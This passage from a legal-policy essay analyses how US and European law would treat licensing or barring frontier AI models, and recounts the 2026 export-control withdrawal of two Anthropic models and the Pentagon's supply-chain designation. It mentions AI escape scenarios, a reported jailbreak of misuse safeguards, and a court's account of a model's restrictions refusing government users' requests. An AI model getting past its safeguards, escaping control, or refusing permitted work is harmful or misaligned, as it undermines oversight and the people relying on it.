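Maximin seems to favour regulation only if regulation is safe. Suppose an agency must decide whether to allow the release of a powerful model and considers three scenarios, each with invented death tolls.

| Scenario | Release allowed | Release barred |
|---|---|---|
| The model escapes human control for good | 8 billion | 0 |
| A pandemic begins, and the model could speed up a cure | 10 million | 500 million |
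| A hostile state would take the lead if the model were barred, then lose control of its own AI | 0 | 8 billion |

If the agency considers only the first scenario, maximin requires it to bar the release. Adding the pandemic does not change the result, because 500 million deaths are still fewer than 8 billion. Once the third scenario is added, either policy could end in extinction, so maximin cannot rank them.

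Some theorists break such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes. That would favour release here, because 10 million deaths are fewer than 500 million. But a decision with humanity's survival at stake would then depend on a guess about a pandemic. A slight change to either worst-case scenario could also change the result. If someone argued that a million people would survive the hostile state's disaster, maximin would again favour barring the release, however unlikely the scenario was.

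An obvious fix is to ignore scenarios below a minimum level of plausibility. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defended a limited precautionary principle in 2006, required the outcomes considered to be realistic. Masur's probability threshold for security cases has the same purpose, but it requires a probability estimate, which nobody can give for a conjectural hazard. A minimum standard of evidence is more practical, and *Pfizer* and *EC–Hormones* already provide one. Under these rulings, a scenario counts only if a scientific assessment supports it and addresses the specific danger.

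The same standard has to apply to the harms of regulating, which helps break the tie in the table. The third scenario assumes, like the first, that people can permanently lose control of an AI, and also that barring this model would give a hostile state the lead. If the first scenario lacks enough evidence to count, so does the third. That leaves the pandemic, and maximin favours release if researchers can show that the model would speed up a cure. If the first scenario meets the standard and the third does not, maximin favours barring the release. If both meet it, the two options are tied again.

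A plausibility requirement therefore excludes invented disasters but leaves two problems. First, the outcome depends heavily on where officials set the standard, a political choice that they should make in public and before they know which model it will affect. Second, a scenario that barely meets the standard still outweighs everything less terrible. Proportionality limits the second problem because the agency must look for a less restrictive measure before it imposes a ban. In the example, it might give medical researchers supervised access to the model while keeping the weights secure. That would preserve most of the help against a pandemic and reduce at least some of the danger of misuse, whichever extinction scenario one believed.

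### The sample rule under European principles

The sample rule's burden of proof causes serious problems under the First Amendment, but it would probably survive in Europe if legislators treated frontier models like medicines and required prior approval. The rule's threshold could also trigger closer examination, as the AI Act's does.

A refusal would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. The rule lets the agency bar a model without scientific assessment, merely because the developer did not prove a negative. Under *Pfizer*, the agency would need expert advice on the danger and a reasoned answer to any expert who disagreed. *EC–Hormones* suggests that the advice should concern this model, or at least models with the same tested ability. Proportionality would require the agency to consider supervised access before barring the model completely, and the Commission's guidance would require it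 to keep gathering evidence and to review its decision.

If the agency defended a refusal with a worst-case argument, the developer could reply that the refusal might itself cause a disaster. The agency would then have to show that its own scenario had better evidence, and that no milder measure would address that scenario.

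## Who may decide, and what reasons they must give

Even a well-supported refusal would fail in an American court if the agency had no authority to issue it. If Congress enacted the sample rule as a statute, a judge would ask whether Congress had left too much for the agency to decide. If an agency adopted the rule under an older statute, the judge would ask whether Congress had given the agency the power to do so.

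### How much Congress must decide itself

The *nondelegation doctrine* bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to anyone else. Congress may still leave an agency wide discretion if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), six Supreme Court justices used this test to uphold a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Phone companies must pay the fund whatever amount is "sufficient", and a nonprofit group argued that the word set no upper limit. Justice Elena Kagan answered that it sets a ceiling as well as a floor, because an amount far larger than the fund needs is not what "sufficient" means.

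The ceiling was an adequate limit because the rest of the statute restricted the money to services that were essential, affordable and already in wide use. Congress could let the list of services change as technology advanced, because those conditions stayed the same.

The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the nondelegation doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. One statute let the president ban shipments of certain petroleum but gave no guidance on when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries. But the Court has upheld instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". In the air-quality case, *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the justices said that a statute need not supply a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much.

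*Whitman* helps the sample rule, whose key word, "unacceptable", has no number attached. But the justices want more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy, and the rule gives very little. It states a general aim, preventing catastrophe, but does not specify which harms count, how likely they must be or what to weigh against them. The threshold of 10^26 operations does not fill this gap, because it still leaves the agency almost unlimited power. Kagan made the same point about a law letting an agency collect any sum up to $5 trillion, which would contain a number but barely limit the agency.

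The agency could not repair a defective delegation by publishing its own definition of "unacceptable". The Supreme Court rejected this kind of fix in *Whitman*, because choosing the definition would itself exercise the power that Congress had failed to limit. A court could instead read the statute narrowly. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens required a finding of significant risk partly to avoid this constitutional question. Justice William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, would have held the delegation invalid.

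The sample rule would probably survive a nondelegation challenge today. A *Harvard Law Review* case note, also titled *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and says hopes of reviving it rose after four justices showed interest in 2019. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, suggests that the Court has lost interest in a revival because it now controls agencies by other means, mainly by reading their statutes strictly.

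### Clear authority for large decisions

Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court reviewed a 2015 plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act let EPA base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction". EPA decided that the best system included moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. Six justices held that a decision to restructure the country's energy market needed "clear congressional authorization", which the Act's general wording did not provide.

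The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine looks more tenuous after *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that lets presidents "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Six justices held that the statute did not authorise tariffs, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine. Those three stressed that no president had used the statute this way in half a century, and they refused to make an exception for emergencies. The other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

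An AI agency relying on an old, general statute would still have to persuade justices who rejected the tariffs on either ground. Its best approach would be to present its rule as a national-security measure. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, and he and two other justices dissented in the tariff case. The three justices who applied the doctrine to the tariffs emphasised that the Constitution gives only Congress the power to tax, so they might be more flexible about a rule that raised no revenue.

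Judges also no longer defer to an agency's view of what its statute means. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they must find the best reading themselves. *The Nondelegation Doctrine After Loper Bright* (Keane, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unclear statute. If the words could mean several things, the court chooses the meaning. If the statute is unclear about who should define a term, the court may conclude that Congress left the definition to the agency.

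Under the sample rule, a judge would therefore decide whether "release" includes selling access through a developer's servers. The agency could argue that Congress left "unacceptable" for it to define, as Congress often does with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". But the more power the agency claims this way, the more likely a nondelegation challenge becomes.

*Loper Bright* also makes older rules easier to challenge. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns against broad agency power, reports that the Eighth Circuit recently refused to defer to the Federal Reserve and struck down its 21-cent cap on debit-card fees. The plaintiff, a truck stop, opened years after the Reserve adopted the cap, but the Supreme Court had earlier let it sue because the time limit runs from a plaintiff's own injury. A start-up could similarly challenge an AI rule long after the agency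 adopted it.

### Whether an existing statute allows licensing

The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviewed eleven groups of federal powers and concluded that, in short, they are not enough to oversee these models. The most promising was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president influence industry for the "national defense". The Mercatus Center explains that the statute defines this term to include homeland security, energy and emergency preparedness.

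President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make AI developers report on training and safety tests, under an order that President Trump has since revoked. Critics said that the Act concerns production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI considered that objection legally dubious, since one section gives the president broad power to collect information. The Act offers less support for a licence requirement. Officials could in theory use the president's power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to reserve scarce chips for developers who met safety conditions, but no president has used that power since the end of the Cold War. During COVID-19, officials used the Act to get more masks and ventilators made. Mark and Scher add that model weights are not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. Congress renewed the Act in 2019 until September 2025,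 so a president who relied on it now would need a later renewal.

Other powers cover only part of the problem. The Export Administration Regulations require licences for many sales abroad but generally exempt software published without restrictions. Lawfare doubts that letting a foreigner use a model remotely counts as an export. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive or unfair practices, but it cannot make developers get its approval before release. The Federal Aviation Administration could refuse to certify an aircraft that relies on an unsafe model, but that would not stop the model's release for other uses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes voluntary standards and cannot enforce them.

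In 2026 the Trump administration turned to a voluntary review of frontier models, which the Center for American Progress calls voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path to federal regulation of openly published weights after the Supreme Court's recent rulings, in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. A new statute would remove most of these difficulties. It need not list every restriction, but it should state that the agency may license models and whether that power covers training, published weights and paid access.

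### Fair notice

A law can give an agency enough guidance and still be too vague for the people who must obey it. Constitutional due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids and set standards that prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulations than in criminal laws or restrictions on speech.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows how a law about risk can fail. A clause in a federal statute lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to ignore what the defendant had done and instead imagine the ordinary version of the crime, then decide whether it was risky enough. The Supreme Court held the clause void because both steps were guesswork. It did not question the many laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk"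 to real conduct.

The sample rule could fall on either side of that line. If the agency measures what a particular model helps people do, it applies "unacceptable risk" to something real, as in the laws the Court accepted. If officials have to imagine how a future AI might escape control and then decide whether that danger is too great, their method is much closer to the one in *Johnson*.

A licensing rule has one advantage over the statute in *Johnson*. A developer who asks permission learns the agency's view before it can break the rule, so nobody goes to prison for guessing wrong. But the developer may already have paid for the training run, and it cannot design a model to meet an unstated standard. The agency could largely fix this by publishing its tests and passing scores, since courts let regulations clarify a vague law. It would then have to give notice of any changes before enforcing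 them. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside penalties against broadcasters because the commission had tightened its policy on fleeting expletives and nudity only after the programmes aired.

### The reasons an agency must give

An agency with clear authority can still lose in court if it explains its decision badly. In *arbitrary-and-capricious review*, a court checks whether an agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the government required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically, and estimated that this would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Carmakers planned to meet the requirement almost entirely with automatic belts that people could detach. In 1981 a new administration withdrew the rule, reasoning that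 many people would detach the belts.

All nine justices found this arbitrary, because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. The Court said judges can strike down a decision if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to reflect expertise. The agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and its lawyers cannot supply better reasons later.

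The justices accepted that agencies must often act under uncertainty, but held that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty". An AI agency would break this rule if it barred a model because nobody could be sure of its effects. It would also err if it barred a release without considering supervised access through the developer's servers, just as the agency in *State Farm* erred by not considering an airbag requirement. *State Farm* also applies to deregulation, so a later administration could not abandon a licensing rule without explaining why the evidence behind it no longer mattered.

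Costs may also count as an important aspect of the problem. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA had to consider cost before deciding whether it was "appropriate" to regulate power plants. A court might read "unacceptable" the same way and require the agency to consider what the public loses when it bars a model.

### Predictions and thin evidence

Judges are more lenient when an agency has to predict something science cannot yet settle. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), decided 18 days before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court upheld without dissent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption, used when assessing new reactors, that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Court reasoned that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must be "at its most deferential".

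The justices deferred to the commission's prediction partly because it had disclosed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and deliberately overestimated the radiation released at earlier stages. An AI agency could try to earn similar deference by publishing the range of expert views and showing which of its assumptions exaggerate the danger and which understate it. The case does not support caution in general, because the commission's assumption made nuclear power look safer. The same deference would protect an AI agency that dismissed a danger.

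A court may uphold an agency's prediction even when the data behind it are thin, as the Supreme Court did unanimously in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted to relax limits on owning several media outlets in one market, and concluded that this was unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities. Its figures had serious gaps, and it received little when it asked the public for better evidence, but the Court found the prediction reasonable. Agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies. This helps an AI regulator facing a question nobody has studied. But the FCC had at least tried to find out, and an agency that could test a model and chose not to would look much less reasonable.

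In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend an EPA plan because the agency had probably not given a reasoned answer to an objection. The plan was meant to reduce air pollution drifting from 23 states into their neighbours, and EPA had used data from all 23 to decide which controls were worth their cost. Critics objected that the same controls might not make sense if some states dropped out. Court orders then removed 12 states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought that hardly anyone had raised the objection and that EPA's method did not depend on the number of states.

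The ruling was preliminary, but developers can easily copy the tactic. They could ask whether barring an American model would still protect anyone if a foreign company published the weights of a similarly capable one. The agency might have a good answer, such as the value of a delay, but it would need to put that answer in writing before it acted.

### Remote disasters in environmental review

Courts have long decided which unlikely disasters an agency must consider under the National Environmental Policy Act, the environmental-study statute that the plaintiffs invoked against the Large Hadron Collider. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Morton* (1972), a case about offshore oil, the D.C. Circuit held that officials need not discuss alternatives that were only "remote and speculative". Later courts also applied the phrase to harms.

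White House regulations once required a worst-case analysis when important information was missing. In 1986 officials replaced this requirement with a duty to consider low-probability catastrophic effects, but only if the analysis was supported by "credible scientific evidence" and not based on "pure conjecture". The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989. The White House rescinded the regulations in 2025, but the test is still a useful American counterpart to *Pfizer* because it excludes conjecture without requiring a particular probability.

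Appeals courts disagree about whether regulators must study the risk of terrorist attacks on nuclear plants. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the commission had refused to study an attack on a used-fuel storage site in California, saying that the possibility was too remote and that nobody could calculate its likelihood. The Ninth Circuit rejected both reasons. It found that the government's heavy spending to prevent such attacks made it hard to call the risk negligible, and that the commission could assess the risk without putting a number on it. The commission then studied the risk, found no significant effect, and won when its opponents sued again.

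The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in 2009, in a case about an ageing reactor in New Jersey. It held that renewing the plant's licence would not be a close enough cause of an attack, because a terrorist would have to commit a crime in between. It relied partly on a Supreme Court ruling that fear of another accident at Three Mile Island was not an environmental effect, since a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world".

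The disagreement matters for AI misuse, where the harm also depends on a criminal act after the model is released. On the Third Circuit's reasoning, an agency approving a model might not have to study biological attacks. That would not prevent it from studying them, or from refusing a licence because of them if its statute allowed. These cases concern what an agency *must* consider, and a danger too remote to trigger that duty may still be within the agency's power to address.

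*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) gives agencies more freedom to decide the scope of their environmental reviews. The D.C. Circuit had faulted a 3,600-page review of an 88-mile oil railway in Utah for not adequately examining the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Five justices told judges to give agencies substantial deference about which effects to study, and held that agencies need not examine separate projects elsewhere. A federal licence for an AI model might require environmental review, but after *Seven County* an opponent would struggle to force the agency to examine a long chain of future events.

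### Exempting AI rules from the usual procedures

Before adopting a rule, a federal agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments and answers the important ones. This process is called *notice and comment*. Mark and Scher fear that AI will change faster than any agency can follow these steps. White House review of a proposal can take up to 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version another 90. The total is 210 to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule, or 360 days if a complicated proposal gets a 180-day comment period. The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires an agency to get approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say this can take 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, because their total omits the final 60-day review. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from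 notice and comment, White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) presents the analysis as a starting point for later work.

A test designed for one generation of models may be useless for the next, but the timetable for notice and comment applies to general rules. The Administrative Procedure Act treats a decision on one licence as an order, which needs no public comment. An agency could therefore use notice and comment once to adopt its main criteria, including a way to update tests, and then decide on each new model without repeating the process.

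The three exemptions would also differ greatly in the harm they do. White House review comes from an executive order that private parties cannot enforce in court, so removing it would not weaken a developer's lawsuit, but the agency would lose an outside check on its estimates of costs and benefits. An exemption from the paperwork statute also seems fairly harmless if it covers only the few companies that train the largest models.

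Removing public comment would do much more harm. Developers hold most of the evidence, and independent researchers often find faults in tests that the testers missed. The objection in *Ohio v. EPA* was in the record because people could file it before EPA made its decision. Without comments, a court could still apply *State Farm*, but it would review a record that the agency had assembled alone. The agency would also learn from lawsuits about mistakes it could have corrected in a draft. Congress would also have to word the exemption carefully, because exempting AI licensing from the entire Administrative Procedure Act could remove the right to arbitrary-and-capricious review along with the delay.

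Existing law lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause". Mark and Scher cite a 2012 audit which found that agencies had issued about a third of major rules without first publishing a proposal. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit let officials skip comment when adopting rules for revoking the licences of foreign pilots who posed a security threat. In 2022 the Supreme Court accepted an urgent vaccination rule for health workers, but three months later a federal judge in Florida struck down the CDC's mask requirement for travellers, partly because the agency had not justified skipping comment.

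A narrower exemption would give the agency most of the speed it needs. Congress could let an urgent testing rule take effect at once, require the agency to invite comments immediately after, and end the rule after perhaps nine months unless the agency had answered them. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly proposes a statutory AI security agency with emergency powers designed for the purpose. The Cato Institute wants any new regime to cover only significant risks and to subject regulators to constitutional checks. According to Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, President Trump's June 2026 order on AI instead relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

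### The record behind the sample rule

Courts review an agency's decision on its *record*, the evidence and reasoning it had when it decided. If Congress gave an agency clear power to license models, the record behind the sample rule would have to contain at least:

- **Evidence for the threshold.** The agency should compare models above and below 10^26 operations. If 3 of 10 larger models showed a dangerous ability and 2 of 10 smaller ones did too, the figure would separate them poorly, and the agency would have to explain why it had not tested for the ability directly.
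- **A definition of "unacceptable".** It should name the harms that count, the size and likelihood that matter, and the evidence a developer can offer to get a licence.
- **Each step from model to catastrophe.** The agency should mark each step as demonstrated, projected or conjectural, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong.
- **The best contrary evidence.** This includes failed attempts to reproduce a test, experts who disagree, and the agency's reasons for rejecting them.
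- **Milder measures.** The agency should explain why each would not be enough, and what the public would lose under each option.
- **Answers to serious objections.** Comparable foreign models are the obvious example.

To refuse a license, the agency would need a further record about the specific model. If it relied on the word "may" to refuse one developer and license another with similar test results, it would still have to explain under *State Farm* why it treated them differently.

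## Emergency orders and secret review of AI models

In June 2026 federal officials made Anthropic withdraw two AI models for nearly three weeks without publishing a standard, inviting comments or releasing their evidence. They relied on export-control law, which lets them decide on a restriction and impose it by letter the same day. That summer they also designed a voluntary, confidential review of developers' new models. The export restriction ended too soon for a court to examine it properly. Two courts have reached opposite results in a related dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

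### A voluntary review with classified criteria

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Partly in response, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process through which developers could show the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on a classified test of their ability to attack computers and not on risks from biological weapons or loss of control.

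An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days instead of 30, but Trump dropped it for fear of stifling innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The centre also asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or while they still disagree with the developer. The order's text lets the developer go ahead, because it rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance. But another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that felt forced to wait could not sue for a breach of that rule.

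Later events made the word "voluntary" harder to believe. The law firm HSF Kramer and the Center for American Progress describe most of the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary review. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both. |
| 26 June | Commerce allows a limited set of vetted users to have Mythos 5. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a few partners only, at the government's request. |
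| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restriction, and Anthropic restores access from 1 July. |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes the review framework but does not publish it. |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. Two weeks after the Commerce letter, it agreed to wait, although nobody had ordered it to. The Center for American Progress considers the letter an implicit threat to every frontier developer. That is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI might have agreed anyway. A developer that waits because it fears an order is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, except that it has no refusal to challenge in court. In early November, the technology news site The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information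 on the framework.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including that of its own foreign employees. The government did not publish the letter, but an official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably tell citizens from foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

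Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. The dispute concerned a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In that account, a company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after Anthropic refused. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

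Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Testers from the company, the American and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

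Anthropic and the government agree that someone got past a safeguard, so the hazard has been demonstrated in that narrow sense. They disagree about how much the jailbreak would help an attacker. Anthropic had sales to protect, the government was already fighting the company in court, and neither published enough for an outsider to decide who was right.

### How export law lets officials act in a day

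The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and *technology*, meaning information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Exporters usually check a published list to see whether they need a licence. But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also send one company an *"is informed" letter*, telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The bureau had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Its regulations allow the letters where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach certain uses or users, which is close to the sample rule's wording.

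A *deemed export* occurs when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has similar protection. A conversation between two engineers in the same California office can therefore require a licence.

Commerce did not publish its legal basis, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. Model weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so a restriction on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Some of those employees might be needed to repair the safeguards. A model's answers might also count as technology if they help people carry out cyberattacks. Or Commerce might claim that letting a foreigner use the model is an export. This third possibility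 best matches the letter as Anthropic described it but has the weakest legal support. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The second possibility has stronger support. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the export rules cover information based on its content, whether a person or a model wrote it. The exemption for published information would not always apply, since a model can combine public facts into unpublished information and each answer goes to only one user. The developer would probably count as the exporter and could be liable even if a user manipulated the model, because civil liability for export violations does not require fault.

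The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with ordinary questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that the separate arms export rules would probably control. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate. If ordinary use of any frontier model can break export rules, officials have a legal ground for acting against almost every developer and can choose which one receives a letter.

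In most fields, a court could require an explanation for that choice. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on notice and comment, hearings, and judicial review. Under the 2018 Act, the government should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after considering the economic effects, but because of the exemption, a company cannot ask a court to enforce that limit in an ordinary suit.

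### Testing the order

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government announced no standard that Fable had failed. The classified test in the June order did not exist yet. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no frontier developer could release anything. A simple calculation supports this. If 10,000 people attack a model's safeguards and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of finding some narrow gap, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 22,000. A workable standard would have to specify how much harm a jailbreak must make possible, and the baseline for measuring that harm.

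The evidence that Anthropic received was also thin. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak. Officials may have kept stronger evidence secret, but they could have described the category of attack and the improvement over other models without publishing a method that hackers could copy.

The government seems to have treated comparable models differently. Commerce reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and it dealt with GPT-5.6 through a request. One possible explanation is that OpenAI agreed to the government's request while Anthropic, by Sacks's account, refused one. Another is that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and linked it to the Pentagon's earlier break with the company, although administration allies denied any connection.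 An agency subject to *State Farm* would have had to explain the difference in writing, but Commerce did not have to, so nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is correct.

Anthropic had no quick way to get the kind of judicial review that Judge Warren gave in the *Progressive* case. It negotiated instead, and Commerce lifted the restriction after 18 days. HSF Kramer suggests other companies may also do better by negotiating than by suing. That is sensible advice for a company whose product is losing value every week, but it means the most affected party may never challenge the government's legal theory in court. Legion, a customer with staff in Canada that sells legal technology, did sue, claiming that losing the models had seriously harmed its business.

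### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In late 2025 it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

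Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits.

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) applies a three-part test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. Lin found all three, because Anthropic had publicly debated how the government should use AI, the measures threatened to cripple the company, and officials had attacked its "arrogance" and ideology when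 they announced the measures.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. It argued that Anthropic's position in the contract talks had destroyed its trust in the company. Lin noted that the two restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised Claude. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The day after the designation, an official told the company that the two sides were very close to a deal.

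The security evidence consisted mainly of a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. It relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models after the military installed them. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin called the remaining fear of sabotage "undisputedly hypothetical". She also found the measures far too broad to address that fear, because they covered agencies with no role in security and private deals unrelated to the military. She held that the designation violated the First Amendment, constitutional due process and the statute, and that it was arbitrary and capricious. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

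Anthropic challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend it during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also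 disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim because it found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The statute's references to sabotage and malicious functions support her reading because they suggest hidden interference. But the government can cite a broader phrase in the same definition, which includes anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product.

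Henderson's reading sets the clearer limit on what counts as a supply-chain risk. If open restrictions count, so might any product whose seller refuses to allow every lawful military use. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas mentioned at the hearing the Pentagon's concern that Claude is unpredictable. Every frontier model is unpredictable, so this concern cannot explain why only one company deserved the label.

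The two rulings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The statute in the California case requires a risk from "an adversary", while the one in the D.C. Circuit case refers to "any person". Lin was judging a boycott that extended well beyond the military's own purchases, and she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion. Its majority could rely on actual refusals, and the only projection it had to accept was that Claude might fail the military again. Judges have good reason to defer to a military buyer on that point, but they would have less reason to defer if officials used the same evidence to stop the public from using the model.

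On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the 25 September decision remained in force.

### What a court can still review

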